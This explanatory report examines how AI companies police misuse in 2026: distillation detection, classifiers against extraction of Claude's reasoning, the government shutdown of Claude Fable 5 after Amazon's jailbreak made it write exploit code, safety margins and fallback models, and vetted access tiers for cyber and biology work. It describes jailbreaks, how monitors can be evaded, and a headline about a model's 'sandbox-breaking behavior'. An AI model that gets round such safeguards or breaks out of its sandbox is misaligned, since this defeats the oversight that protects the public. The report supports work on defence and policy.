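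The two kinds of evidence work better together. In one of Khilar's tests, knowing 30% of a campaign's accounts was enough to find 96% to 100% of them by looking for others with similar requests. A shared credit card could reveal the first 30%. The test was easier than real detection, because Khilar set the thresholds with hindsight and told the detector how many accounts to look for.

A provider can also test for coordination by slowing a suspicious group of accounts at random times and watching whether the work moves elsewhere, as Alibaba's did after the ban. In simulations, the test caught every campaign that moved its work, but it took twelve weeks and also flagged legitimate teams with backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time.

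Other methods examine the student after training, either by comparing its outputs statistically with the teacher's or by looking for a watermark. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider uses a secret key to put in its model's answers, in the hope that a student will learn it. *Watermark Basins* (2026) measures how often such a test flags models that never learned from the watermarked teacher. When the test was set to flag 5% of these models, it flagged 4.3% with the typical key but about a quarter with the worst of 1,000 keys. A company that relied on such a key could make a false accusation in public.

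### Making the answers less useful

Anthropic has also tried to limit what distillers can take, which does not require identifying every one of them first. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. For newer models, a rule Anthropic calls "preserved thinking" prevents customers from changing earlier parts of a conversation to get at the hidden reasoning.

According to Anthropic, on several models the rule applies only to API accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, because distillation abuse is most concentrated among new accounts. On those models, the rule therefore restricts an honest company that signed up in September but not one that signed up in July. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the rule applies to everyone.

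A classifier enforces this rule by blocking attempts to extract the reasoning. 许 reports that it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests, and that accounts that keep trying get stricter usage limits. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false positive rate below 0.1%.

Even at that rate, heavy users may notice the errors. If the classifier blocked exactly 0.1% of harmless requests at random, a customer who sent 500 of them would have a chance of

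1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

of losing at least one, and would pay for it. In practice the errors would probably cluster among customers who ask about Claude's reasoning for legitimate reasons, such as developers fixing a fault in their software.

If the classifier drives distillers away, a larger share of the requests it blocks will be legitimate, just as precision fell in the earlier example of a successful identity check.

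Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) reported early evidence suggesting that distillers were harvesting around 90% to 99% less data. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this range refers to the amount of reasoning text they extracted. Distillers can still train on Claude's final answers and summaries, and Anthropic cannot measure distillation that it does not recognize.

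Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, some within two hours of their first attempt, according to 许. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, who pay for what they use.

Distillers may also move to a less protected model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu first tried to copy the cyber abilities of Claude Fable, gave up because of that model's safeguards, and turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model.

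### Innocent customers of a reseller

When Anthropic bans a reseller's accounts, everyone using them loses access. Anthropic describes one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them was drafting a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Banning the account because of that customer would also have cut off the others, whatever they were doing.

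Whether those others count as false positives depends on the rule. Anthropic intended the regional ban to exclude a student in Shanghai who uses Claude to correct her English, but not a developer in Berlin who chose the same reseller for its low price and could have opened an account directly. Under a behavior-based control aimed at distillation, blocking either of them would be a false positive.

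The student and the developer are unlikely to appear in Anthropic's count of overturned bans. They have no accounts of their own, and the reseller, which opened the banned account under a false name, has little reason to appeal. Both may also lose any money they paid the reseller in advance.

People whose requests Moonshot relayed would lose less, because Moonshot could go back to answering with its own model. The owner of a stolen API key could lose more, because canceling the key also stops the owner's software until someone installs a new key, while leaving it active lets the thief run up the owner's bill.

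Blocking only the distillation requests would spare the reseller's other customers, but it would also leave the reseller in business, with thousands of accounts for the next distiller. Anthropic can instead require the holder of a suspicious account to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. This does not help a customer who is not the account holder.

Bans interrupt access only briefly for some of these customers. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life scientists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, the operator was back within days.

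## The June 2026 nationality order on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's regional ban depends on where a customer is and who owns the customer's company. In June 2026 the US government imposed a stricter identity-based control, which restricted access to two of Anthropic's models by each user's nationality. Anthropic could not check nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. They returned less than three weeks later with a new behavior-based control and no nationality check.

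### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 was for a small group of approved partners and had fewer safeguards.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one.

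Amazon told Anthropic promptly, but the finding also reached the government. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

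At 1 p.m. on June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic, under threat of criminal and civil penalties, to get a license before providing either model abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick relaxed the order for some users of Mythos 5 on June 26 and withdrew it on June 30. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

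### Sorting people by nationality

The order was a list twice over, because it sorted people by nationality and models by name.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that "foreign person" covers anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, as well as organizations incorporated elsewhere. A French engineer on a business trip to Chicago could not use Fable 5, but a French colleague with U.S. permanent residence could. An American using it from Paris would have needed a license, since the letter covered every destination abroad. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees.

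The information an online service normally has does not reveal a user's citizenship. An internet address gives a rough location, and a payment card shows where somebody banks. Anthropic could have asked users to state their nationality, but verifying their answers would have meant collecting passports and residence permits. The order took effect immediately, however, and Anthropic put the number of people with access to the model in the hundreds of millions.

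Many users also reach a model through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that foreign employees and contractors might use a restricted model through an internal tool or an autonomous agent without logging in to Claude. Anthropic would have seen only the corporate customer, not the individual users, so each customer would have had to check its own staff and users.

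Every American citizen and lawful resident who lost access to Fable 5 in the United States was a false positive under the order's own terms. If the purpose was to keep the model from foreign intelligence services, nearly all the foreign users who lost access were false positives too. If 1,000 of 100 million users had worked for such services, the suspension would have blocked about 100,000 innocent users for each one who did.

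Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, was one of the customers cut off. It sued the government on June 23, according to The Next Web (2026). *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5.

Even a working nationality check would probably not have stopped an intelligence service for long. Resellers had already opened thousands of Claude accounts under false identities to get around the regional ban, and a government agency has more money and better forgers. It could also pay an American to open an account.

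The June 26 letter used an allowlist instead. It let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organizations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic could comply because it only had to know which organization a customer was. Lutnick could change the annex at any time. An allowlist would not have worked for Fable 5 because its users were mostly members of the public, and nobody could name them in advance.

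### Sorting models by name

The order named two models and left every other model alone. Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also produce the one exploit demonstration. It named eight:

- Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8
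- GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
- Kimi K2.7

None of the eight needed a license, and Kimi comes from a Chinese company. If the demonstration was dangerous, the order left at least eight other sources of it untouched, and a harmless demonstration would have been a poor reason to withdraw Fable 5.

The government's defenders can reply that the demonstration mattered because it suggested that other things might get past the safeguards. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, a small hole in Fable 5's safeguards is more serious than a lack of safeguards on Haiku 4.5, because Fable 5's underlying model can do more damage. Anthropic itself wrote that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model.

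That is a reasonable argument for treating the two models differently, but it needs evidence that the Amazon technique could unlock those stronger abilities, and Anthropic found that it did not. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She thought the model had given the researchers the kind of help defenders need.

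On June 18, four members of Congress asked for the government's evidence. In their letter, published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), they asked whether the capability of concern was unique to one developer or model and whether the Commerce Department had evaluated all models against the same standard.

### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Harvard Law Review notes that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

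Officials gave a fuller account through the press. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak and that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw the model. He said Amodei refused and the administration issued the order reluctantly. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access.

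Anthropic gave a different account of that day, saying that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new model releases, because every safeguard in use is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak.

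Nolan also cites Semafor's reporting that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using them to require a license for every foreign person in the world.

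Lawyers also doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user receives the model's answers but not its weights, the numbers that make up the working model. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Legion raised the question in its lawsuit but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

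### What the government obtained

Lutnick's June 30 letter lists three commitments by Anthropic, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. The company agreed to proactively detect and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity. None of these commitments requires it to check anyone's nationality.

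Anthropic's own announcement is more specific. The company promised officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and share its misuse reports with them before publication. It would also provide staff and computing power for joint research and help write a voluntary industry standard.

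The government kept the power to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) criticizes the letter for setting no criteria for reimposing the requirement and offering no hearing or appeal. The firm had represented Legion against the government, but its criticism matches the terms it quotes from the letter.

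### The new classifier

Fable 5 already had safety classifiers when it was released. Anthropic responded to the Amazon report by training an improved one that targets the behavior in the report. The process for a flagged request is as follows:

1. The classifier detects a request related to a protected subject, such as cybersecurity.
2. It stops Fable 5 from answering.
3. The system sends the request to a less capable model, which was Opus 4.8 at the time.
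4. The user sees a notice that this has happened.

This substitution is called fallback. It makes false positives less disruptive, since a programmer whose harmless request triggers the classifier still gets an answer from a good model. However, an attacker also gets an answer from that model unless its own safeguards prevent it. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's attack tests on the later Fable 5.1, every successful break took place on the fallback model.

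Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a person who tried 100 times would have a chance of

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

of getting through at least once. That is less alarming than it looks, because the technique exposed only routine defensive work and a hundred blocked attempts would be conspicuous. But the 99% applies to one technique, and an attacker is free to look for another.

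Anthropic therefore supplements the classifier by training the model to decline dangerous requests and by searching past traffic for patterns of misuse. With Fable 5, it began requiring business customers to let it keep their traffic for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks spread over many requests. This requirement conflicted with the zero data retention that some law firms and hospitals want.

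The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick issued the order.

### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, as well as those that are plainly dangerous. It calls this extra range of blocked requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release.

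To illustrate the effect of a larger margin, suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks and blocks everything at or above a cutoff. Suppose also that 200 of 1,000,000 coding requests are harmful.

| Cutoff | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 1,000 | 15% |
| 50 | 4 | 20,000 | 1% |

Lowering the cutoff catches 16 more harmful requests and blocks 19,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the 16 could do and how much worse the fallback model's answers are.

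The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. If a jailbreak lowers every request's risk score by 25 points, a request for routine defensive help that would normally score 60 scores 35 and gets through at a cutoff of either 50 or 80. A request for a working attack that would normally score 95 scores 70, which gets through at a cutoff of 80 but not at 50. With the lower cutoff, the jailbreak yields only help that was unlikely to do harm.

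Anthropic classifies a jailbreak that gets no further than this as minor, and it puts the Amazon finding in that category. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behavior, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviors. In the example, a universal jailbreak might take 60 points off every request, and no tolerable margin would be large enough to cover that.

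Before the release, more than 1,000 hours of testing in an external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief initial test, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant.

In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed scale for judging how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since been drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if eight other models could do the same thing. A shared scale would have let the two sides argue about the same question, but it would not have settled whether officials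 should trust Anthropic's tests.

### How often the safeguards interrupt people

At the release of Fable 5, Anthropic said that its safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The figure is a share of sessions, not of individual requests, and the difference is large. If every session had 20 requests and flags fell at random, 5% of sessions would correspond to

1 − 0.95^(1/20) ≈ 0.26%

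of requests. Neither number is a false positive rate, because some of the flags were correct.

The average also does not show how unevenly users were affected. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biology student would trigger a classifier constantly, while someone who used Fable 5 to write marketing copy might never trigger one.

It did so because harmful and beneficial biology can look the same. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by studying toxic parts of snake venom. A state weapons program could present its work as this kind of research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative to a very broad classifier was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months while researchers built a more precise one.

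Anthropic released the more precise classifier on August 7. It learns from a "constitution", a set of written rules on what to allow and block. Anthropic rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

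If all the requests that the new classifier allows are harmless, at least about 85 of every 100 of the old classifier's fallbacks were false positives. After the change, users could ask about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

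The classifier that Anthropic trained in response to the Amazon report flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged the increase on June 30 but did not say how large it was. The government's intervention therefore replaced a ban on everyone with a smaller, lasting burden that falls mainly on programmers.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, like their predecessors, are the same model with different safeguards. paddo reports that in Anthropic's own benchmark results, published in September, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, because cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The gap is therefore a fairly direct measure of how much the safeguards lowered the score on this test.

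### Narrower classifiers and their cost

Classifiers can make far fewer errors when they cover less. Anthropic's researchers have published two versions of a method for training classifiers from a written constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations with Claude, or about 19 conversations. The paper describes the extra computation as moderate.

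The second version uses less compute because it works in two stages. A very simple detector called a linear probe checks every exchange as the model writes. A larger classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, then examines only a few of them more closely.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that this system refused 0.05% of real requests. The researchers measured its 3.5% computing overhead relative to the previous generation of classifiers, not to an unprotected model. Testers found no universal jailbreak that drew answers to all eight of their target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

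If 0.05% of requests were refused, about 1% of 20-request sessions would include a refusal, compared with Anthropic's figure of just under 5% for Fable 5. The comparison is rough because real sessions vary in length and flagged requests tend to cluster by user. Most of the difference probably comes from what the classifiers cover. Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, whereas Fable 5's classifiers covered hacking, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation.

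### Fable 5.2

The current version, Fable 5.2, came out on November 9, 2026, and still uses behavior-based safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that the number of blocked requests fell by 55% in early testing and that, according to Anthropic, the protection is just as strong as before.

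Both statements can be true only if the classifiers have become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, not just less strict. The 55% cannot be applied to the 5% of sessions from June because Anthropic changed the safeguards several times in between.

Fable 5.2 still uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organizations that need the abilities blocked in Fable for cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos.

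## Vetted access to cyber and biology models

AI companies vet some customers because a classifier often can't tell a defender's request from an attacker's. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from the programmer or from a thief who has copied the code. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* gives another example, in which the ordinary version of GPT-5.5 flags a request for a program that exploits a published flaw in a web programming tool. An attacker could use such a program, but a defender also needs one to confirm that a patch works.

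Knowing who is asking changes the odds that a request comes from an attacker, even though it doesn't make the request any clearer. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 in 50 anonymous users who ask for exploit code are attackers, compared with 1 in 5,000 verified security professionals. Refusing 5,000 people from each group would stop 100 attackers among the anonymous users but only one among the professionals, and would turn away nearly 5,000 honest people in each case. A provider could reasonably refuse the anonymous users and help the professionals, even if their requests were identical. The actual gap between the two groups depends on how hard it is for an attacker to pass the check.

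### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, partly to remedy false positives. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, monitors sent suspicious traffic to a weaker model, and affected users could get the better model back by verifying their identity. OpenAI wanted very few people to need the program.

The program, now called Daybreak, has since become the only way to access some of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers, Blue and Red, in August. OpenAI now describes the levels of access as follows.

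| Access | Who can apply | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | General models with normal safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some general models |
| Daybreak Red | Organizations | Fewer refusals on more general models, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber for penetration testing and exploit development |
| Red with separate model approval | Organizations | GPT-6 Cyber as well |

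Blue and Red access differ greatly for the most sensitive work. OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced techniques, such as getting around a login or linking several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue removes an outer layer of safeguards that screens requests, but OpenAI also trained Sol to refuse such requests, and approval does not change that training. The test covers work that Blue is not meant for, so it does not show how much Blue helps with ordinary defensive tasks such as analyzing malware.

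An individual who wants Blue access goes through these steps:

1. The applicant takes out a paid plan and turns on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and login codes sent by email or text.
2. The applicant registers at least two ways to sign in, one of them a physical security key. This small device holds a secret that nobody can copy off it.
3. The applicant verifies their identity. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, this involves a government ID, KYC checks and further "trust signals" such as the health of the applicant's device. An outside company, Persona, runs the check.
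4. The applicant chooses which security key to use for Daybreak.
5. OpenAI decides whether to approve the request, taking into account the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could help defenders in general.

OpenAI appears to have postponed the deadline for the security key. Its August announcement said individual members would need one from September 1, and Biometric Update reported the same date. OpenAI's current help page gives existing members until October 1.

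After an organization is approved, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular users or for a particular project, which is a section of the organization's API account with its own keys. A bank can therefore reduce safeguards for its security team without also reducing them for the public using its customer-service chatbot.

GPT-6 Cyber, released on November 5, has further restrictions. OpenAI rates its cyber capability as "Critical", one level above GPT-5.6 Cyber, and requires customers to list the internet addresses from which they will use it. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI at first limited the model to a small number of approved customers.

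According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This addresses a risk that vetting customers cannot reduce, which is that an honest tester's agent might also break into a server next to the one it was told to test.

### Anthropic's programs for Mythos

Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, so Anthropic has to decide who can use it. Anthropic began with Project Glasswing, which let selected organizations use an early version of Mythos to find weaknesses in important software. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that on June 2 Anthropic added 150 organizations in industries such as power, healthcare and communications, for a total of about 200.

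Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains that, to Anthropic's knowledge, no AI developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release, and that cyber safeguards are hard to make both strong and precise. Fable 5 came out a week after the expansion, with safeguards that interrupted a lot of harmless work.

A company can now apply for access instead of waiting for Anthropic to select it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, introduced in October, that cover Mythos 5.2 and several other models.

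| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, exploit development | High-risk tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | 2 days | 2 weeks | None |

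Applicants for higher tiers must provide more evidence. For Defense Access, applicants verify their identity or business, describe their security work and confirm that they have certain security controls. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs proof of its standing, such as professional accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, advertises its services, employs at least two certified testers and can provide a recent client reference or a redacted report. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

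Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. An in-house testing team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Claude could not verify this kind of permission when GTG-1002 claimed to be testing defenses. But Anthropic still relies on the team's word for each test.

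Approval relaxes only the cyber safeguards, so a penetration tester using Mythos still cannot get help with restricted biology. Every tier also forbids some activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

Anthropic offers Mythos in a more limited form through Claude Security, which scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* says that customers on its Enterprise plans can run these scans with Mythos. Limiting the model to one task makes it less useful to an attacker, although someone with stolen code could still scan it for weaknesses.

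### Access for biologists

Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government. While it was being set up, biologists and chemists had to use the weaker Opus models for professional research, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. Its announcement *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that the first participants had enrolled, and its announcement *Claude Mythos 5.2* now invites life scientists to apply. Neither announcement lists criteria like those for the cyber tiers.

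Scientists in other fields lose little by using Fable instead of Mythos. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 75.3%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

OpenAI's biology program is open only to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* explains that OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls and the intended use. Approved users get more detailed answers, but OpenAI continues to monitor them and to block help with weapons. Applicants request a form from their account representative, so an independent biologist has no way to get one.

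### ID checks on other customers

Outside these programs, companies also ask some customers for identification. OpenAI introduced verification in April 2025 for organizations that use its API. Anthropic began checking the identity of some Claude users in April 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that Anthropic may ask users for identification when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine checks. Users need an original passport, driver's license or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, digital licenses or student cards. Persona, which also handles OpenAI's checks, stores the images, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal.

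An earlier version of *Identity verification on Claude* said that users could be banned even after completing verification, for reasons that included being under 18 or having opened the account from an unsupported location. Rules like these give people in those groups a reason to borrow someone else's ID, even if they only want Claude's help with homework.

### Why scarce accounts help a weak detector

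Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* makes a more general case for combining identity checks with monitoring. Redwood, an AI safety research organization, wrote it when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current. It assumes that attackers will sometimes get past any model's safeguards and discusses how a provider could still prevent a catastrophe.

For biology, Redwood suggests removing risky material from the main model's training data and offering a separate biology model to customers who have submitted a passport, for instance. Several AI monitors would read every exchange, and human experts would examine the most suspicious. If the experts found evidence of bioterrorism, the provider would permanently ban the user and inform the FBI.

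The monitors would not have to be very reliable, because a would-be bioterrorist would need a lot of help and the provider would have to catch only one request. Suppose a weapon takes 100 requests, and experts can examine the most suspicious 0.1% of all traffic. If each of the attacker's requests has a 5% chance of being caught, the chance of catching the attacker before the last request is complete is

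1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%.

This works only if a ban keeps the attacker out. At a 5% detection rate, 100 requests would lead to about five bans. An attacker who could open a new account after each ban would need about six accounts, which could cost less than a dollar in total if the only check is a code sent by text message. If every account required a different passport and face, the attacker would need six accomplices or good forgeries, and each ban could start a criminal investigation.

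The result depends heavily on how many requests an attacker needs. Redwood acknowledges that a few excellent answers, perhaps between 1 and 30, could be enough to make a model dangerous. With the same 5% detection rate, the provider would catch 79% of attackers who needed 30 requests but only 40% of those who needed 10.

It also assumes that each request has an independent chance of being caught. If one attacker in ten found a trick that hid every request from all the monitors, at least 10% of attackers would succeed, no matter how many requests they made. Redwood thinks such a trick would be hard to find because attackers would be banned while experimenting. But they could practice on models that anyone can download, and Redwood recommends that the provider's own testers do the same.

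Even with a 99.4% detection rate, at least one of 200 attackers would probably get through. Redwood proposes that the provider respond to evidence of attempts. If the FBI had more than three open investigations into people using the model to build biological weapons, the provider would either shut the service down or make detection substantially more reliable.

Redwood considers cybercrime easier to manage in one respect, because the damage builds up over many requests. It estimates that keeping damage below $100 million might require stopping only campaigns that total more than about 100,000 requests. That estimate assumes AI mainly makes human hackers' labor cheaper, so the threshold may be too high for agents that can carry out most of an intrusion themselves.

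Identity checks are harder for cybersecurity, though, because a provider cannot easily separate hacking from ordinary programming and may not want to ask every programmer for identification. As a compromise, Daybreak and Anthropic's program let everyone use the general models with strict safeguards and require proof of identity only from people who want looser safeguards.

### A proposal for biological design tools

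Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose a more detailed system for AI tools that design proteins and other biological molecules. Software can compare a new design with known pathogens, but it cannot reliably predict whether an unfamiliar design would be dangerous. The authors therefore want providers to pay more attention to who is using the tool. Their system has three layers:

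1. **Vouching by institutions.** A scientist applies through a university, company laboratory or similar institution, which confirms the person's identity and intended use. The provider keeps a list of institutions it trusts and refuses anyone on government exclusion lists.
2. **Screening of outputs.** Software compares each design with known pathogens and hazardous functions. The provider can freeze a flagged design until a person has reviewed it.
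3. **Monitoring over time.** The provider looks for activity that does not fit the declared purpose, and a person reviews the case before anyone loses access.

For example, a scientist developing an influenza vaccine might produce designs that resemble viral proteins. The software would flag them, and a reviewer would see that they fit the project. The same designs from someone who had declared a study of mitochondrial genomes would prompt a closer investigation.

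The declared purpose is stronger evidence of intent here than in a chat with Claude, because an institution has checked it and the scientist's later behavior can contradict it. However, a careful attacker would choose a purpose that explained the suspicious designs. Someone who wanted to modify a virus would claim to be working on a vaccine, and the institution would have to notice the lie.

Feldman and colleagues argue that the system would exclude few legitimate users, because turning a design into something physical takes a laboratory, and laboratories usually belong to institutions. An independent researcher could ask an institution to sponsor them. But any misuse would damage the institution's standing, so it would have little reason to sponsor a stranger. Feldman and colleagues treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of possible danger, when it may only mean that the person has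 no contacts.

Under the proposal, providers would also share lists of people and institutions whose access they have revoked, which could spread one provider's mistake to the others. The indicators that AI companies share about distillers carry the same risk. The proposal leaves appeals to each provider.

Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded state could set up a front institution and that their system cannot control models that people run on their own computers. They see the system mainly as a deterrent to individuals acting alone.

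### Stolen, rented and forged identities

The new security requirements make a vetted account much harder to steal. A Daybreak member's account has no password login, so a thief can't get in by phishing for a password and would have to obtain the physical key. A stolen API key for GPT-6 Cyber would work only from an approved internet address.

Anthropic also limits how long a stolen API key is useful. Members of its cyber program must replace their keys at least every seven days, and the Red Team and Specialized tiers require keys to be turned off entirely in Anthropic's developer console. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys either. The attackers Anthropic linked to ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks, so under the seven-day rule they would have had to steal at least two more.

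None of this stops an account holder who cooperates with the attacker. A verified researcher could sign in with the correct key and rent out the session. Both companies forbid members to share access with outsiders. In Anthropic's console, an organization that exceeds the user limit for the Red Team or Specialized tier loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. But sharing a single login would not exceed the limit. The provider would have to detect this from a change in behavior, such as a researcher who studied phone apps starting to probe foreign banks.

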